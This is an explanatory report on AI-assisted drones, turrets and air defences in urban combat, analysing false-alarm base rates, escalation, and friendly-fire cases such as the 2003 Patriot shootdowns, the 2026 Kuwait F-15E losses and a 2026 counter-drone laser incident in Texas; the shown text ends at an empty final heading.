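# AI-controlled drones and automated defences in urban combat: reliability, friendly fire and escalation between machines

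## How automated weapons work in a city, and three ways they go wrong

Automated weapons carry out some or all of an attack without a person at the controls. Navies have used them since the 1970s, in the form of radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Armies now also have small drones, ground robots and machine-gun turrets with software that finds or follows targets in camera images. When soldiers and manufacturers refer to "AI" in these weapons, they mostly mean this kind of software, which has learned from many example images what a tank or a drone looks like. The war between Russia and Ukraine has sped up the technology's development, and some of these weapons now guard cities, where an enemy drone or vehicle is among many harmless objects.

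### From detection to firing

An attack follows roughly the same steps whether people or machines carry it out. First, a sensor such as a camera or radar detects an object. Classification determines whether it is a bird or a drone, a tractor or a tank, friendly or enemy. Tracking follows the object as it moves and predicts where it will be a moment later. The remaining steps are deciding whether to fire, firing, and checking what the shot hit.

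The US military divides the same chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) use this list to argue that autonomy belongs to single functions and not to a whole vehicle. A drone may fly itself home but still need a pilot for every shot. They also note that following a vehicle a soldier has already identified as an enemy is a much less troubling job for a machine than finding that vehicle.

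Both sides in Ukraine fly huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap attack drones that a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how builders add AI to these drones. They attach a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that lets the drone navigate by itself and recognise objects in the picture so that the pilot can lock on to one. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the software stores an image of the target and stays locked on to it even when the target moves.

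After that the pilot can let go of the controls, and the drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres on its own, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Crews can often destroy a target with one or two drones where they used to need eight or nine. Automating the final stretch of flight helps because pilots tend to lose their radio link near the target, where jammers are often strongest.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish two kinds of weapon that manufacturers market as having "last mile" autonomy. In some, the software makes the final choice of target within tight limits that the operators set beforehand. In others, it takes over only if the link to the operator fails. They worry about the reliability of both, and give the example of a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise training on more than 800,000 image frames. At cinema speed, that is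 under ten hours of film. The comparison is slightly unfair, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of a film, but it does show that the number is less impressive than it sounds.

Gun turrets automate more of the steps between detecting a target and firing. According to Ukraine's defence minister, cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026), one turret's software detects an enemy drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and the operator presses a button to confirm the shot. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that by October 2026 more than a dozen AI-guided turrets stood near Kyiv to stop jet-powered attack drones.

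Larger air defences are the most automated, and have been for a long time. The radar detects an object, a computer compares its speed, height and heading with stored criteria, and in automatic mode the system can launch without human approval. Part of the reason for this automation is that an incoming missile resembles few other things. Lundgren and Wood observe that software identifies vehicles and aircraft more reliably than it tells a combatant from a civilian. Armed ground robots are the least automated. They have to get round craters, rubble and wire, while a drone in the air meets few obstacles, and operators generally still drive them and fire their guns from a distance.

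In early 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* stated that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. That generalisation has become less secure, especially since July 2026, when a Russian drone reportedly chose its own target in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

### Who approves the attack

People use the terms for automated weapons loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers who apply several different terms to any weapon that works without constant human control, and warns that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy such weapons.

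An automated system responds to sensor readings in pre-set ways. One example is a ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed. A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance, however much the software helps. The most common example is the ordinary FPV drone. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. An old example is Israel's Harpy, which searches for an enemy radar and dives on it.

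The ship's gun also fits the last definition, and so does a landmine. Lundgren and Wood make the point about landmines when discussing the nearly identical wording in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons. There is no sharp technical line between automated and autonomous, and they prefer to treat autonomy as a sliding scale. In practice, "automated" refers to how simple the machine's responses are, and "autonomous" means that nobody approves the individual target.

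Two more terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack, like the turret operator with the button. With a human on the loop, the machine begins the attack while someone who can stop it watches, like the crew of an air-defence battery in automatic mode. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even with a human on the loop.

A drone that flies its last kilometre alone to a target that a person picked has a human in the loop. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. Under its glossary, an operator can select a particular tank or formation of tanks, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target. If the order is to hit any tank of a certain type that turns up, the machine selects the target, even though the drone and its software might be the same as when a person picks the tank.

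An operator's approval may be a weak safeguard. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military publication, summarises research showing that people are poor at noticing rare errors in an automated process they only watch, and that they come to trust the machine too much, known as automation bias. An operator who presses "confirm" every time the box on the screen turns red is formally in the loop but isn't checking the machine's decisions.

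American planners expect humans to have a less direct role. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In today's systems a human initiates the actions, so this change would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was speaking of the present.

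### Why cities are hard

Image recognition struggles with clutter even in open country. The Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check its target locks. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for streets. They would probably be no better, because streets are full of wet asphalt, glass and parked cars.

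Buildings also interrupt tracking. A van drives behind an apartment block, the software loses it, and a similar van comes out on the other side. If the second van matches the stored image well enough, the software locks onto it instead. A pilot watching through the drone's camera may not notice the switch, because the picture shows only a narrow slice of the scene. The Forge's essay mentions this "soda straw" effect as one cause of misdirected drone strikes in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

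Concrete weakens the radio link between pilot and drone, and a building in the way can cut it, which makes some drones switch to their own software. Some crews instead steer through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind the drone. Jamming doesn't affect the fibre, but it can snag on a corner. Buildings also cause errors in satellite navigation. A receiver works out its position from the travel time of signals from several satellites, and a signal that bounces off a façade arrives late. Radio waves cover 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so a delay that small makes a satellite seem 30 metres further away than it is. The resulting error, which would hardly matter in a field, may put the drone on the wrong side of a city street or of a geofence, a boundary set in software outside which the weapon may not fly or attack.

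In a city, civilians also live above the street where soldiers fight, and two friendly units may hold neighbouring buildings without seeing each other. Short sightlines leave little time to react. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so a guard with 50 metres of clear view has under two seconds. A Ukrainian air force spokesman put the range of the turrets near Kyiv at just over one kilometre in good conditions, according to the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж's *Украйна сваля руски дронове с картечници, управлявани от изкуствен интелект*. If a jet drone flies at 500 kilometres an hour (an assumed speed), that range gives about seven seconds to detect it, classify it, aim and press the button.

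Militaries have long used a system called identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognise their own side. A radar or missile battery sends out a coded radio question, and equipment on a friendly aircraft or vehicle sends back a coded answer. The system can identify friends but not enemies, because an object that doesn't answer may be an airliner, a friendly aircraft with broken equipment or an outdated code, or a friend behind a building that blocks the signal. Most foot soldiers and small drones carry no IFF equipment, so nearly everything in a street fight fails to answer.

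### Why most alarms can be wrong

The mix of hostile and harmless objects in view affects reliability, separately from the quality of the sensors. Suppose a defence system that most people would call good is tracking 1,000 objects over a city, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile objects, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects it wrongly marks as hostile, is 2%.

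On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 real threats and 19.8 (2%) of the 990 harmless objects. About two thirds of its 29.3 alarms are therefore false.

The general rule, with *p* for the hostile share of all objects, *d* for the share of hostile objects caught and *f* for the false alarm rate, is:

share of alarms that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

Leave the machine alone and change only the number of hostile objects, and the result swings from one extreme to the other:

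| Hostile objects per 1,000 | Real threats flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 95% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |

An engineer who tests this system on a range where half the objects are targets will correctly report that 98% of its alarms are right. Above a quiet district, where few objects are targets and police drones and birds are also flying, most of its alarms will be wrong.

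Better detection would barely help, because even if the system caught all 10 hostile objects, 66% of its alarms would still be wrong. Lowering the false alarm rate helps more, but it would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% to get wrong alarms down to one in ten. It is easier to add a second sensor with the same error rates and sound an alarm only when both flag an object. The number of harmless objects flagged then drops from 19.8 to 0.4, and only about 4% of alarms are wrong, but the system misses one real threat in ten instead of one in twenty. This works only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. Two cameras that record the same glint on a wet road will probably give the same result. An operator will also very often agree with the software if the only evidence is a picture in which the software has already drawn a box.

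A wrong alarm is not yet a wrong shot, of course. It becomes one when nobody has the time or the means to check.

### Malfunction, friendly fire and escalation

A malfunction occurs when a machine does not do what its makers and users intended, for example because a motor stops or a program contains a bug. The Department of Defense defines "failure" more broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated. The broader definition makes sense because a tracker can jump to the wrong van without being broken in the ordinary sense. Since the lowest possible risk would require never firing, the Department takes minimising failures to mean reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

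Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces, made while trying to hit an enemy. It can happen without a malfunction. For example, a battery's rules might treat any fast, descending object that gives no IFF response as a missile. If a friendly aircraft with dead IFF equipment comes in to land, the battery will shoot it down while working exactly as designed. A mistaken attack on civilians is not friendly fire, and it is a malfunction only if something in the weapon went wrong. The Department calls such an attack an unintended engagement, which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers friendly fire.

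Escalation happens between the two sides, so inspecting the weapon will not reveal it. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, adopts an earlier RAND definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. One side may therefore cross the other's threshold without knowing it.

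Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a malfunction or a bomb on the wrong target. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that the other side sees as more hostile than intended. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site in Bosnia because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

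Automated weapons could cause accidental or inadvertent escalation. If a software fault makes a turret fire across a ceasefire line and the other side answers in force, the escalation is accidental. It is inadvertent if a commander switches the turrets to automatic mode as a precaution and the enemy takes this for preparation to attack. Testing and careful procedures can prevent the software fault but not the misreading. Avoiding that depends on knowing where the opponent's thresholds lie, as Mazarr and colleagues stress.

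The side that is attacked often cannot tell whether the attack was deliberate or a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, using the automated Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter despite conflicting data and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran's leaders treated the attack as deliberate and called for war against America, and The Forge's essay uses this to argue that such errors escalate conflicts. But within the month Iran also accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq, so the case is good evidence that a victim will see intent in a mistake, but rather poor evidence that more fighting must follow. Governments in 1988 also had at least days to explain themselves and think. In a hypothesized "flash war", opposing automated systems could escalate a clash faster than people can intervene.

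## Air defences that shot down allied aircraft: Iraq 2003 and Kuwait 2026

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British bomber and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery. The shootdowns are probably the best documented cases of friendly fire involving a highly automated weapon. They happened outside cities, but the Patriot crews faced much the same problem as the turret operators near Kyiv, who have seconds to pick out a few hostile objects among many harmless ones.

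A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where soldiers watch radar screens. The computer tracks each object and marks it with a symbol that classifies it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Patriot has an automatic mode, as is common in large air defences, and a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must authorise every shot.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, considered its rules too "brittle" for that airspace, meaning that they coped badly with ambiguous objects. The Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode. But in the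 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step of shooting it down, so crews switched to automatic.

In 2003 Patriot was again used to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that it was not assigned to shoot at aircraft. Crews could, however, fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In both shootdowns the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

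### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry's findings. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

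The computer's stored criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its runway met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery also sent an IFF query and got no reply. Coalition aircraft used two relevant IFF modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit gave no warning of certain power failures, so the crew didn't know about the fault. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the flight and found nothing wrong. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, which the inquiry counted as a contributing factor. Loading them might have made no difference, since a power failure that disabled the Tornado's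 Mode 4 could well have disabled its Mode 1 too.

The crew had little information beyond their own radar picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, not that a machine chose targets. The inquiry thought that with more information the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with broken IFF.

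The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched at a range of 25 kilometres, according to FlightGlobal. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence. That seems fair to the crew, but it shows that the rules were badly flawed, because they allowed soldiers to fire on any friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and the wrong angle of descent.

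### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which is what the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were facing, and damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The missile hurt nobody because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

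This time the pilot made the mistake, taking the battery for an enemy one, the Defense Science Board found. IFF gave the pilot no way to query the battery, so it could not correct the error. There seems to be no published figure for how long the pilot had to decide.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the screens to notice that the radar was tracking a friendly aircraft. StrategyPage, a military news site, gives no source for this, so the detail deserves some caution.

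Many pilots thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi anti-aircraft missile, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, whom The National Interest's *Fact* quotes. Nobody has shown that the loss of the Tornado influenced this pilot, but one friendly-fire incident could make another more likely if pilots begin to treat their own side's radars as threats.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that Patriot units therefore put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

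Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays CENTCOM's summary of what happened on the ground. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. Each unit's report made the others more confident that they were tracking a missile.

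Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, describes the second battery's screen in *Blue On Blue*. Army sources later told Riggs that it showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The soldiers could have opened another display to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but they had only seconds, and the battery fired two Patriot missiles before anyone checked. One of the two F/A-18 pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

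The accounts disagree about whether the command centre ordered the battery to fire. According to CENTCOM's summary, it did. According to Hawley, an officer there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the battery should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. Riggs's sources also describe an order to bring the launchers up, which supports Hawley's account. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the question may never be settled.

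The accounts also disagree about what the radar had detected. According to CENTCOM's summary, the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that the symbol was a false track with no object behind it, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot missile flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker for the final approach, and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, even perfect IFF might not have saved White, because a false track cannot reply to a coded signal and any reply from the F/A-18 would have belonged to a different track on the screen.

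The agreement between the two batteries and the command centre was closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and were also hearing each other's reports.

The Army had earlier warnings. A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, but nobody passed this on to the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also watched soldiers in a Kuwaiti command post study an apparent incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, rushed in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

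### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board gave a statistical reason to expect such errors. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, with about 60 Patriot fire units on the ground. These units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen.

The arithmetic is simple. If a battery wrongly fires on a friendly aircraft with probability *e* at each encounter, and there are *N* encounters, then:

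chance of at least one wrongful shot = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

Multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 batteries gives an upper limit of about 2.5 million encounters, since no aircraft flew past every battery. Even if a battery wrongly fired only once in a million encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful shot across all 2.5 million would be about 91%. With a tenth as many encounters, it would still be about 22%.

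Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same period. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, which makes this an unusually lopsided case of the base-rate problem. Patriot's reliability can fairly be described by saying that it left friendly aircraft alone in nearly all of a vast number of encounters, or by saying that two of its eleven engagements (18%), by Hawley's count, were against its own side.

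The formula assumes that errors are independent, but Patriot's were not. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, all of which were probably friendly aircraft. A software fault or interference between radars can produce many errors in one night after weeks without any, so a commander can learn little about such a night from an average error rate.

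None of this made the deaths inevitable. Forces can reduce both *N* and *e*, and the Board urged them to reduce *N* by setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedure had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account. As for *e*, the Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

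### Trained to trust the machine

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead an operator to act on a false alarm, as in 2003, or to miss a danger because the machine has not flagged it.

The Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the RAF's inquiry, and they practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Soldiers who see only true alarms in training will naturally expect the next one to be true. In Kuwait, Riggs reports, Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

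Hawley blames the Army more than the soldiers. After 1991 it cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews, apparently on the theory that a more automated weapon needs less skill. Hawley thinks it needs more, because the operator's remaining job is to step in during unusual cases that the software handles badly. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which prepared crews for routine cases that the software could handle alone. Hawley had described the general problem in a 1992 working paper. It occurred in Iraq in 2003, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything in that paper.

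Boredom made matters worse. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that it is unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably.

"Bias" is arguably an unfair word for what these soldiers did. They had seconds, or at most a minute, to decide, and their screens showed a missile coming at them. Intelligence officers had warned the soldiers who shot down White to expect chemical attacks in that area. Trusting the computer may well have been the best option available.

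On the same night, another battery of the battalion, about 100 miles further south, saw the second F/A-18 change from an unknown object into a ballistic missile on its screen, Riggs's sources said. This crew also had orders to launch, but its officers had more time because they were further back, and they held fire to check the flight data. The aircraft survived. The two batteries had similar equipment and saw the same kind of false symbol, so the extra time seems to have mattered a great deal. This is one comparison from anonymous sources, but it suggests that crews would check the computer's work when they had time, rather than trust it blindly.

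### What the forces changed

The first remedy, putting launchers on standby, failed within days because it left automatic mode switched on. After White's death the Air Force, which already had operational control over the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission to shoot. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The crew of the battery that shot down White had also stopped trusting its screen, and the next day it held fire on all fifteen tracks, none of which was real.

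The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the system's main actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

The US Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. It added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. As of 2017, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley says the official requirement for "positive human control" had come to mean little more than "a warm body" at the control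 station.

He does not conclude that armies should do without automation. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, people approving each shot will be too slow, and some missiles will get through. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. A force that removes the automatic mode to protect its aircraft leaves those areas less protected.

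### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. The United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran two days earlier, and Iran was attacking Gulf states with missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft were also attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely.

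Many people took "air defenses" to mean missiles launched from the ground. Within a day, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. Rogoway (2026) relays that report, which cited three sources familiar with the initial reports, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own sources as saying that ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

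The physical evidence supports the same conclusion. Video showed one F-15E spinning down on fire without its tail fins. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested that the jets were hit from behind, probably by heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads. Such missiles emit no radar signal that could warn the target. A large ground-launched missile would usually do more damage, though Rogoway does not rule one out.

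Why the Kuwaiti pilot failed to recognise the F-15Es is still unclear. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The former pilot said the normal procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, fly close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. Even an F-15E with its IFF switched off would not have been a legitimate target unless it did something hostile. But the Kuwaitis were on edge after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. One of the Journal's sources, cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), said Kuwaiti radar then detected jets flying towards them.

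Iranian pilots have claimed some of the credit. In an interview on Iranian state television on 17 June, three men with hidden faces said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two old F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet in radio silence. They said their raid confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports this as their claim. Their account fits CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft, and a real enemy jet nearby would make the mistake easier to understand. But the pilots had an obvious motive to boast and could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot was thinking. They also dated the raid to the second day of the war, 1 March, whereas the shootdown happened on the morning of 2 March, Kuwait time.

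CENTCOM opened an investigation, but no findings appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in a version updated on 5 October, still cites only CENTCOM's March statement for these three aircraft. The account of the lone Kuwaiti pilot is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

### Was automation to blame?

Some commentators quickly treated the incident as a warning about AI. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared on 5 March, after the reports about the Kuwaiti fighter. It mentioned those reports but said the general consensus blamed a Patriot. It also acknowledged that the public might never learn whether software or people had failed, which weakens the claim in its title. If the press reports are right, a human pilot chose to fire three times.

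Human pilots still make this mistake. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Iranian drones and missiles had just attacked ships and American forces there. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* cites a US official who told CNN that near misses are common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to the drones they are chasing and struggle to identify what they see.

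So friendly fire doesn't require an automated weapon. Confusion and poor identification are the cause whoever fires, but that explains almost nothing, because friendly fire by definition involves a failure of identification. A better test is to ask whether the aircraft in each case would have survived without the automation.

The Tornado probably would have survived without the automated decision. The battery had no orders to shoot at aircraft and fired only because the software labelled this one a missile. A soldier made the final decision, but on evidence that the computer had already interpreted. Whether the F/A-18 would have survived depends on the disputed order. If the officer meant only to get the battery ready, automatic mode caused the launch, and the pilot, White, might have lived under semi-automatic control. If the officer ordered the launch, a person would have launched anyway,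 although the false track would still have come from the machine. In the Kuwait case, press accounts describe no automated decision that could be removed.

These losses don't show whether automated defences shoot down more friendly aircraft than pilots do. Comparing the two would also require counting the encounters that ended safely for each, in similar traffic and under similar attack. Counting only wrecks would mislead, since one pilot's mistaken belief apparently led to the loss of three aircraft over Kuwait.

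In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on its carrier. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy's investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Patriot units in 2003 had similar problems, with missing radios and rote drills. Better training and working radios would have helped whether a person or a computer controlled the launch.

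Automation differs most from human judgement in how far a mistake spreads. A pilot's false belief is usually confined to one cockpit, while a bad classification rule affects every battery that runs the same software. Engineers can correct the rule just as widely by tightening it, but they need a way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and most small drones, unlike fighter aircraft, carry no IFF.

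## A friendly drone shot down by an anti-drone laser: Texas, February 2026

In February 2026, American soldiers near the Mexican border used a laser to destroy a small drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency they were there to support. Nobody died, and the loss was minor compared with those over Iraq and Kuwait. But soldiers in a city are more likely to face small drones like this one, which look much like any other. Two weeks earlier, the use of a similar laser had led to the closure of a large city's airport.

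### The balloon and the closed airport

The laser is called LOCUST and is made by the American company AeroVironment. It is part of a counter-drone system, which joins sensors to a jammer, gun, laser or interceptor. The Army lent one to CBP, according to *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026).

In the second week of February, CBP officers near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, fired the laser at what they thought was a Mexican drug cartel's drone. A US official told NPR (2026) that the target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. According to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the laser hit nothing. The Trump administration blamed a cartel drone for the disruption that followed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had attended a classified briefing, doubted in a letter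 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) that the laser had stopped any specific drone threat.

Late on 10 February the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages American civilian airspace, ordered the airspace over El Paso closed up to 18,000 feet for ten days. Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026) reported in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* that the agency reversed the order after about eight hours. During the closure, airlines cancelled flights and medical evacuation flights had to divert, according to the Office of Senator Heinrich.

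The FAA was more worried about the laser than about any drone, and it had not yet met the Pentagon to review the danger to aircraft. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that a ten-day closure would have ended the day after a safety meeting planned for 20 February. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a risk assessment. A Pentagon nominee told senators that the two had coordinated for 14 months and that the law didn't require FAA approval. *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures* (2026), from the Office of Senator Duckworth, points out that the same law does require a joint risk assessment before use. A defensive weapon can therefore shut down a city's air traffic without damaging anything, because the agencies involved have not agreed on the risk it poses to airliners.

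### The drone near Fort Hancock

Fort Hancock is a small town about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. CBP launched a drone there without telling Joint Task Force-Southern Border, the military command responsible for the area. Soldiers thought the drone was a threat and shot it down, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*. The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA later described the target as "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft.

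The military almost certainly shot down the drone on Wednesday, 25 February, the date given by DefenseScoop, by Altman and Newdick, and by CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) gives Thursday, 26 February, which is the date of the flight restriction. According to CBS News, the incident became public only after the FAA closed nearby airspace late that Thursday.

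One of DefenseScoop's sources said the military had coordinated its use of the laser with the FAA. If so, the agencies had fixed the problem from El Paso, but the drone was still shot down. The soldiers needed to know where CBP was flying, and the FAA could tell them only if CBP had told the FAA.

### What the machine did

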